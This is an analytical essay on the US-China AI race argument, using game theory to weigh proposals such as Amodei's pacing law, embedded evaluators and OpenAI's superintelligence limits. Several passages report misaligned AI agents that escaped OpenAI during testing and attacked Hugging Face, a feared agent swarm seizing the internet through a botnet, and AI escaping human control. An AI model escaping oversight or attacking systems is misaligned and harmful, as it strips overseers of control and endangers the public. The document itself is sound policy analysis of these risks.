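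Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, told clients and reporters not to expect much of a slowdown, because the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma and the country was in a race with China. He compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195. Taken literally, that is a cut of 2.5 percent. If every American developer slowed by that much while Chinese developers kept their pace, the American lead would shrink by about nine days in a year. A complete stop for a year would shrink it by twelve months. Much of the argument over whether a slowdown would help China therefore depends on how much restraint is being proposed.

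### Does a better model bring more power?

In his remark about the defence budget, Bessent assumes that the country with the best models gains power over the others. One objection is that power comes from using AI, and the country that uses it best may not have the best model. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts the United States ahead in capital and computing power, but China ahead in bringing AI into government and industry, open-source models, electricity generation and popular support for AI. If that is right, Chinese factories and ministries might get more out of a slightly weaker model than American ones get out of the best one.

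But Bessent spoke of China pulling away, and a wide enough gap in capability could outweigh better use of weaker models. Some of the best support for this reply comes from people who want more caution. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who helped train AI models, warned in September of systems that could "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". A country that had such a system to itself would not need to wait for its factories to adopt it. But losing a few months of its lead does not yet put a country that far behind. The reply counts against a short pause only if small gaps grow into large ones, which is the fourth premise.

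Coxon's warning also raises a harder objection, that a country gains power from an AI system only if it can control it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that his company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, do what people intend. If no developer has such a plan, neither country gains much by building superintelligence first. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, compares the AI race with the nuclear one, in which the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba before they negotiated limits, and argues for a similar détente now.

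Trump's usual reply is that the danger is a hoax. If he is right, there is no reason to slow down, whatever China does, so the race adds little to his case. The premises about China matter most to people who think a slowdown might make AI safer. Trump has also said the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, but Hubinger worries about controlling the models, which the companies themselves may be unable to do.

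*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), a news report of Trump's remarks in Ireland, contains a better reply, which is that winning would itself help to address the risks. This could be true if the winner paused to work on safety while its rivals were still far behind. But pausing would use up its lead, and Trump has said he wants to keep it.

### How short is the lead, and would China slow down?

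Trump weakens the second premise when he says that the United States is leading "by a lot". Others in Washington are less confident. The Straits Times connects Bessent's warning with American worries about open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run. These models are nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost. On the day Bessent spoke, American security agencies also accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of data that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. Developers can use such material for distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

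If the American lead is long, American companies can pause briefly without losing it. A short lead would mean that China has nearly caught up despite US efforts to deny it the most advanced chips, which makes it harder to believe that a country that loses the lead can never regain it.

Opponents of a slowdown can answer that catching up may soon become much harder. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* explains that Amodei's essay described early signs of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors. If better models produce faster research, a gap of a few months could widen until the trailing country could not catch up. The repeated game would then have a permanent winner, and threats of later punishment would lose their force. This is the strongest support for the fourth premise, but it is still a forecast. Faster research would also make the objection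 about control more serious, because people would have less time to find and correct mistakes in each new model.

The evidence for the third premise consists mostly of public statements. Trump wrote on 14 September that Xi had "just announced" that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". This deserves little weight because Trump was paraphrasing Xi in a post against regulation. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and gave this as the reason for its own push to lead. Someone who thinks like Gao might refuse a joint pause because it would preserve the American lead. They might feel less threatened if American companies slowed down alone, but Gao did not suggest that China would then slow down too.

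China would also be suspicious of an American offer to slow down. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. So Bessent may well be right that China would not pause. But while Washington refuses to discuss a slowdown, it cannot find out what Beijing would accept in exchange for one.

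### Three versions of the argument and the pauses they allow

People who accept the four premises can still disagree about how much of the lead to protect. Suppose the lead is L months and an American policymaker will not let it fall below m. American companies stop training, and Chinese companies continue at a fraction c of their normal speed. A pause of p months then costs cp months of lead, so the longest pause the policymaker will accept is

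p = (L − m)/c.

In the strictest version of this argument, a president who wants to keep the whole lead sets m equal to L, which makes p zero unless China stops completely. In Shenzhen, Trump seemed to rule out a pause even in that case. If so, the American win-set would contain no limit on training, and American companies that agreed to pause could expect no help from Washington.

People close to Trump have still left companies room to slow down voluntarily. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that companies can do so if they think their models are unsafe, according to CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI until March, said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models were really dangerous, but should not ask for special regulatory treatment, as Asianet Newsable's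 *Slow Down AI?* reported. This is hard to reconcile with the national-race argument, since a voluntary pause would reduce the country's lead as much as a compulsory one. Perhaps neither man expects the companies to stop. In the repeated game, a government that does not intervene leaves the threshold for cooperation at 0.75, so a deal is possible between patient companies but has no protection against foreign competition.

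In a second version of the argument, the policymaker accepts restraint while the lead is safe. If the lead is 8 months and the policymaker wants to keep 6, American companies could stop for 2 months with China at full speed, or for 4 months with China at half speed. If a new Chinese model then showed that the lead was really 5 months, the policymaker would accept no pause unless China stopped too, and even then might want to rebuild the lead first. The win-set is therefore small and can disappear suddenly. This instability also weakens a deal between companies, because each has less to lose by cheating on an agreement that may soon end.

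Bessent leans towards this second version when he talks about diplomacy. In May he said the United States could hold useful discussions with China on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In November he described plans for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents and compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same lead, saying that a leader does not open up, but neither man has offered China a pause.

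In the third version, companies delay releases but continue their research. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, comes closest to this position. He opposed an industry-wide slowdown but pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that competitors do the same. Delaying a release does not stop training, so someone who accepts all four premises could ratify a long delay. The win-set would include testing periods and limits on release, but no pause in training. Companies would lose customers, and the country might also be worse off if power comes mainly from using AI.

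Holding back releases does little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July escaped from OpenAI during testing. Release limits also widen the gap between what a company has built and what its competitors can see, and Fudenberg and Koh found that a long gap can make slow development impossible to sustain. At the end of November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models. It also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and imposed a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. A strict opponent of restraint in research would object to the last two steps.

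American voters may accept tighter limits on AI than Trump does. Ferguson cites polling in which almost 80 percent of Trump's voters wanted more regulation of AI. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reports that the Democrats won the midterm elections in November and that a Reuters/Ipsos poll found a bipartisan majority for stricter rules. Investors took the election result badly, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent in a day. But voters who want stricter rules may still reject a pause for the same reason Trump does, that it would let China catch up. Trump also remains the negotiator, and he can refuse an agreement that his country would have ratified.

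## The case that the race argument serves those who make it

American officials and companies also bring up China in debates over domestic rules for AI companies. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China. He added that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The second statement does not follow from the first, because a country could reject a moratorium and still require safety tests.

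Critics suspect that many people who warn about China mainly want to avoid regulation. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the Chinese threat a "performative manipulation" by chief executives and White House officials. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the idea of an arms race as a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. AI Now could be right even if Common Dreams is wrong, because a company can profit from a fear it honestly holds.

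In Putnam's theory, a negotiator can get better terms abroad by exaggerating the opposition at home. Here a company or official uses rivalry abroad (Level I) to narrow the choices at home (Level II). Suppose Congress is choosing between no new rules, compulsory safety tests and a pause. A lobbyist who convinces legislators that China will overtake any country that slows down has ruled out the pause. If legislators also believe that tests would slow the country down, the only choice left is no new rules. Helmut Schmidt used foreign pressure in a similar way at Bonn, but other governments had asked him for a stimulus. The race argument works even if Beijing has asked for nothing, and legislators cannot easily check what Beijing intends.

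### How the argument reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on an academic paper its author co-wrote, dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. Two years later he told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

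The Biden administration took up the argument for other reasons. Some of its officials believed that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it could gain a permanent advantage. In October 2022 the administration restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. Transformer links this policy to researchers who had worked on catastrophic risk and to think tanks funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which Transformer discloses is also its own main funder. This part of the history fits poorly with the idea that the race argument is a pretext, because the controls reduced American chipmakers' sales and the same administration required AI companies to report on safety.

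President Trump revoked those reporting requirements on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the release proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Fear of China, which had supported chip controls and safety reporting under Biden, now supported deregulation.

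By then companies were using the argument against particular laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every request, including faster data-centre construction and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

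According to Responsible Statecraft, security arguments are especially effective in national politics, where lobbyists can present regulation as unpatriotic. But Transformer's history mostly shows who made the argument and what they wanted. It cannot show how many of these decisions would have gone the other way if nobody had mentioned China. The argument also does not always succeed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote a trade association leader who called a ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China", but Congress did not enact it.

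### Does deregulation spread from one country to the other?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the argument affects law. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. His American examples come largely from what companies told the government in 2025. OpenAI warned that state laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, also citing security and innovation.

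Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies enough to matter, and the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers of hasty development. He thinks all three conditions are false. His evidence against the first is a public ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. His case against the second relies partly on research into environmental rules, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Against the third, he argues that deregulation would spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and leave governments less able to control AGI.

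The evidence about the lead is the most direct, but it also complicates Abiri's argument, because a short lead is easier to lose. Abiri answers that such a short lead was not worth much, which is reasonable unless recursive self-improvement makes small gaps grow. The evidence from environmental law is weaker, because a carmaker that takes an extra year to meet an emissions standard does not usually fear that a competitor will become impossible to catch.

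Abiri also thinks that the two countries' deregulation reinforces itself. The process would have four steps:

1. An American company or official cites China as a reason to weaken a rule.
2. The government weakens or drops it.
3. Officials in Beijing point to the American decision as proof that the United States is racing.
4. China relaxes its own rules, and American companies cite this in their next campaign.

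The revocation of Biden's order is a good example of the first two steps, and an anecdote illustrates the third. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. By this account, a document written for an American audience had weakened Chinese advocates of restraint at their own Level II.

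The fourth step has the least support. Abiri's main example is China's 2023 regulation of generative AI. The draft required companies to obtain licences in advance, but the final version dropped this requirement while keeping security assessments and strict controls on content. Beijing made this change in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order that Trump later revoked, so it was not copying American deregulation. It may well have wanted to help its companies compete. Abiri admits that evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that China's AI industry is still among the most heavily regulated in the world, which also makes "China won't regulate" a poor argument against American rules.

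American restraint does not automatically reassure Beijing either. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the state newspaper China Daily called it a coordinated move "to blunt China's AI advance", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wanted American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

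### Is China racing to build general AI?

Many China specialists think Washington has misread what Beijing wants. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to use AI in industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to "explore". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries could use at once. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a crash programme would probably require.

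Graylin adds that Beijing makes its companies seek approval before they buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington now allows them to import. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would be unlikely to impose this rule, but it makes sense for one that wants a domestic chip industry. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the paper behind Transformer's article, wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger version of this view, that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States.

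Defenders of the race argument have evidence too. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party newspaper People's Daily that great powers were competing over AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies have far less money than American ones, but Graylin himself estimates that China's lag has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months.

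Some Chinese companies also seem willing to go to great lengths to close the gap. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic is a competitor, and distillation shows only that a company wants to catch up, not that it wants to be first. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) argues that Chinese developers closed the gap at the Communist Party's behest. Graylin disagrees because the companies compete fiercely with each other and DeepSeek's advances surprised Beijing as well as Washington. But he accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

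The evidence for a Chinese crash programme to build AGI is thin. The evidence is much stronger that capable Chinese companies are working close to the frontier and that their government wants them to succeed. That may be reason enough to worry about a long American pause, because a Chinese company could take the lead even if Beijing had no plan to build AGI. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a two-week safety test.

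China's aims could also change. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent" on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking China. They note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Chinese leaders who took that seriously might decide they needed one too.

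### The race as a stag hunt

Some critics argue that "race" is the wrong model altogether. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, prefer the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, while a hunter alone can catch only a rabbit. Each hunter prefers the stag but will go after it only if they trust the others to do the same.

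The difference from a prisoner's dilemma is easiest to see with numbers, which are again only illustrative. Give each country 4 if both show restraint, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it shows restraint alone. A country that expects the other to hold back now does best by holding back too, because 4 is more than 3. If p is the probability that the other country will hold back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth

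3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Restraint is the better choice when p is above two-thirds. An American government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 80 percent will hold back. If lobbyists persuade it that the chance is only 50 percent, it will race, although neither country's interests have changed. Beijing then sees the United States racing and has a good reason to race as well. A false claim about a race could become true in this way, which is one of Arbel and Tokson's main worries.

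The conclusion depends on racing alone being worth only 3. If it were worth 5, because the winner gained a large military advantage, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not help in a single round. Babic and Wong reason that both countries can gain because one country's use of an AI model does not prevent the other from using it. That is true of an open model that anybody can download, but military power is relative, so a military gain for China is often a loss for the United States.

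Graylin accepts this distinction. He thinks the commercial contest resembles a repeated stag hunt and the security contest a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He also uses the stag hunt in a different way, with the United States hunting the stag of superintelligence alone while China collects hares by applying AI across its economy. This version of the analogy is strained, because a lone hunter cannot catch a stag, whereas an American company might build superintelligence without Chinese help. He advises both countries to concentrate on applications first and pursue superintelligence together later, once they understand the risks better.

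### Sincere fear and strategic use

An argument can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. If benefiting discredited an argument, it would also discredit Graylin's, since he spent decades building technology businesses in China. A speaker's interests are a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on their word, and to check what they do when the China argument would cost them money.

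Chip exports are a useful test, because anyone who fears Chinese AI has a reason not to sell China the hardware for it. Nvidia, whose chief executive sided with Trump against a slowdown, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which warns in advertisements that America is in a race with China. It also belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that has resisted tighter chip controls. Phenomenal World (2025) argues more broadly that American technology companies lost enthusiasm for the controls once the controls limited their profits.

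Nvidia's position may still be sincere. David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. But since both of Nvidia's positions help it sell chips, they are weak evidence of what its executives fear. Anthropic's support for chip controls is only slightly better evidence. It sells models, so the controls hold back its Chinese competitors and cost it little directly. OpenAI gave up potential customers when it barred users in China, and Babic and Wong attribute that decision to Altman's belief that the United States should not cooperate with China.

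What people say in private can also help show whether they believe the race argument. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials were unusually blunt in background conversations, tying almost every decision on AI to beating China. These officials had less to gain from exaggerating than a company asking for public money, and their policies matched what they said.

A third test is whether the speaker would accept a rule that caused little delay, or one that also applied to China. A person who truly fears losing the lead should be able to say roughly how many months of delay a rule would cause, and should drop the objection if the answer is close to zero. Some people who cite China pass at least part of this test. Treasury Secretary Bessent says that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they build, and Anthropic has asked the government to develop the capacity to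 test powerful models quickly. Amodei uses both the race argument and the safety argument. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recalls that he warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He may have changed his mind because his company's interests changed, or because Chinese models became much better.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. These questions can be put to anyone who makes the race argument without first judging whether they are sincere.

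Some defenders of a tougher line think Washington has paid too little attention to China. NIPP, a security think tank, complains that the AI Action Plan mentions China only twice and lacks geopolitical perspective. Others say that the leading American companies' calls for safety serve the companies themselves. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, a Beijing analyst says these companies are using safety to turn a short technical lead into lasting barriers against competitors. David Sacks has called their proposal "regulatory capture".

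## The case AI companies make for rules that bind their rivals

A company that wants to be careful has a good reason to ask for a law that also binds its rivals, though it is natural for Sacks to suspect a trick, since companies rarely ask governments to restrict them. In the repeated game with a foreign rival, two domestic companies earn 2 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, and a company that holds back alone earns −1. Neither will stop first, but both would gain from a law that stopped them both. They would not need to be patient or trust each other. A company that would break a voluntary agreement because it needs money soon can still support a law that it expects the government to enforce on everyone.

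That support depends on how much the companies would lose to the foreign rival. If each restrained company loses f, joint restraint is worth 3 − f to each of them, while joint racing is still worth 1, so they prefer the law only if f is below 2. If f is above 2, they have a reason to ask for something that also affects the rival, such as an international rule or measures that slow the rival down.

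### Calls for oversight since 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI asked for both national and international rules. Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should license the most powerful models. A week later he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested a limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Such an agency would solve the problem of the foreign rival only if China let its inspectors in, and a country can later expel inspectors, as North Korea did twice with those of the nuclear agency.

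In 2026 the calls became more frequent, and more of them concerned national law. In June, Amodei wrote that the measures Anthropic had long supported, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, "are not enough". He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate on AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) counts the letter among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposals. The signatures suggested that many employees would accept a slower pace if it applied everywhere.

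The chief executives followed in September. On the 9th, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, which his main American rivals backed. Altman then told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The companies were therefore asking for rules at both of Putnam's levels, domestic and international.

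In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, who used to review foreign investments at the US Treasury, explains the sudden agreement as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will too. Martin adds that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Even executives who sincerely wanted to slow down had to expect investors to object.

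### Amodei's three steps

In January, Amodei considered a slowdown in AI development unworkable because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that two things had convinced him by September that the pace had to fall. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

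He also thought that developers could now make better use of extra time. In 2023, he wrote, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. With current models, an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. None of this answers his January objection about autocracies, however, so his plan had to deal with them separately. It has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

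- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company takes in a team of evaluators on a continuing basis. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
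- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance, while keeping export controls.

Evaluators would shorten the time a company can race in secret, which makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated game. Anthropic committed on its own to letting evaluators in, which gives up far less than stopping its research alone would, and OpenAI followed. The promise may have weakened since. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property.

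Coordination among democracies would address the race between American companies, but the companies cannot easily arrange it themselves. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so a safety pact could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Only global coordination would restrain Chinese companies, and he promises least about that step. Until global coordination succeeds, his plan relies on the American lead and the export controls that protect it.

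### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from coordination to legislation. His proposed law would cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
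2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. Safety work could go ahead, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
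5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

The waiting period is the most specific of the five, and a simple calculation shows how much progress a company might lose by waiting. Suppose research goes at normal speed with the old model and would go v times as fast with the new one. A company that waits w months then loses (v − 1)w months of progress. If the new model would speed research up by a quarter, a three-month wait loses about three weeks. If it would double the speed, the same wait loses three months. The loss is therefore small while AI helps researchers only modestly and large once self-improvement takes hold, which is when Amodei most wants to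 slow development and when a Chinese company that did not wait would gain most.

Amodei thinks American models are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is 6 months and China progresses at its usual speed, the United States could wait eight times without falling behind at the lower estimate of the lead lost per wait, but only twice at the higher estimate. The evaluator METR has reported that Anthropic's rate of progress almost doubled in a year, mainly because of its own AI, though the company withheld much of the evidence. More than one new model contributed to that increase, so a single wait would probably reduce the lead by less than the higher estimate, at least for now.

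The law would not need China's consent, but fear of China could stop Congress from passing it. Amodei therefore pairs it with measures against Chinese developers. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, end remote access from China to data centres, and take stricter action against distillation. He argues that a protected lead would give American companies room to be careful. In the repeated game, such measures reduce the foreign loss, f. If they cut it from 1 to 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 on racing would bring the threshold back to 0.5. Without them, the government would need a penalty of 1.

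Amodei wants the rules to be mandatory, as in aviation or medicine, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He welcomed the voluntary White House Accord but does not think it is enough. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obeyed the federal rules.

### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

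Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Only Amodei's worry about authoritarian states depends on what China does. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he objects only to stopping alone, and an agreement with Beijing could remove that objection. If he would not, a full pause is outside his win-set even with China's consent. Mowshowitz suspects Amodei would not favour such a pause, and finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or would notice in time if it couldn't.

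Martin describes a more fatalistic view, which he thinks is common in the industry. On this view, if somebody can invent a technology, somebody eventually will, so an indefinite pause is impractical and companies can at most slow development somewhat. This is an argument against relying on a permanent ban, but it has much less force against a pause of a few months for a particular purpose, such as fixing a security problem.

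### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want common standards so that companies do not lose out by being careful, which is the reason the repeated game would suggest. They write that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

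They propose two principles. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

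To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually occur in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. At one in five, the perplexity is 5, so lower is better. Comparing models by perplexity is fair only if they are tested on the same text, were not trained on it and divide it into tokens in a comparable way. Two models with equal perplexity may also differ greatly in how well they use tools or carry out long tasks, so a company's model might gain dangerous abilities while its perplexity barely changed.

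OpenAI has begun publishing its own scores, and Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure. Such a measure could help companies check that others are keeping to a limit. Until they agree on a limit, however, the measure is also the kind of public ranking that makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman and Brockman call the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer", but they assign no specific role to government. That is a retreat from OpenAI's September call for mandatory rules, unless they left the matter for later. In a post the same day, Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot,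 NDTV Profit reported.

A standard without a penalty does not change the payoffs in the repeated game, so the threshold with the foreign rival present stays at 0.75. Better information might still persuade patient companies to cooperate. Those companies would need to trust each other, and the day before both proposals, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

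| Proposal | Players bound | Need for China | Effect on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inspection agency (2023) | Large AI projects in member states | Essential | Removes the loss to a foreign rival |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer, or all American frontier companies under a law | None | Shortens the time for secret racing |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier companies in those countries | None, though a short lead makes it harder | Slows the domestic race |
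| Coordination with authoritarian states | Governments, and companies through them | Essential | Slows the foreign rival by agreement |
| Amodei's five principles with export controls | American frontier companies | None, if the controls work | Penalises racing and reduces the foreign loss |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Companies that agree to them | None at first, but essential for a worldwide limit | Improves information but adds no penalty |

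### How American chemical makers came to support a treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent for domestic rules that spread abroad. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while European producers kept selling them for that use. American producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy in 1980 and fought further restrictions.

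The threat of domestic regulation then grew. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs, and a settlement obliged the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate them. Scientists also discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed an international limit on the growth of CFC production capacity. DuPont, the largest producer, supported worldwide limits too. A year later, governments agreed in Montreal that industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

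An illustrative calculation shows why a company might change sides. Suppose a producer values having no rule at 3, a worldwide rule at 2 and a rule that applies only in the United States at 1. If it expects an American rule with probability q when there is no treaty, refusing the treaty is worth

3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q.

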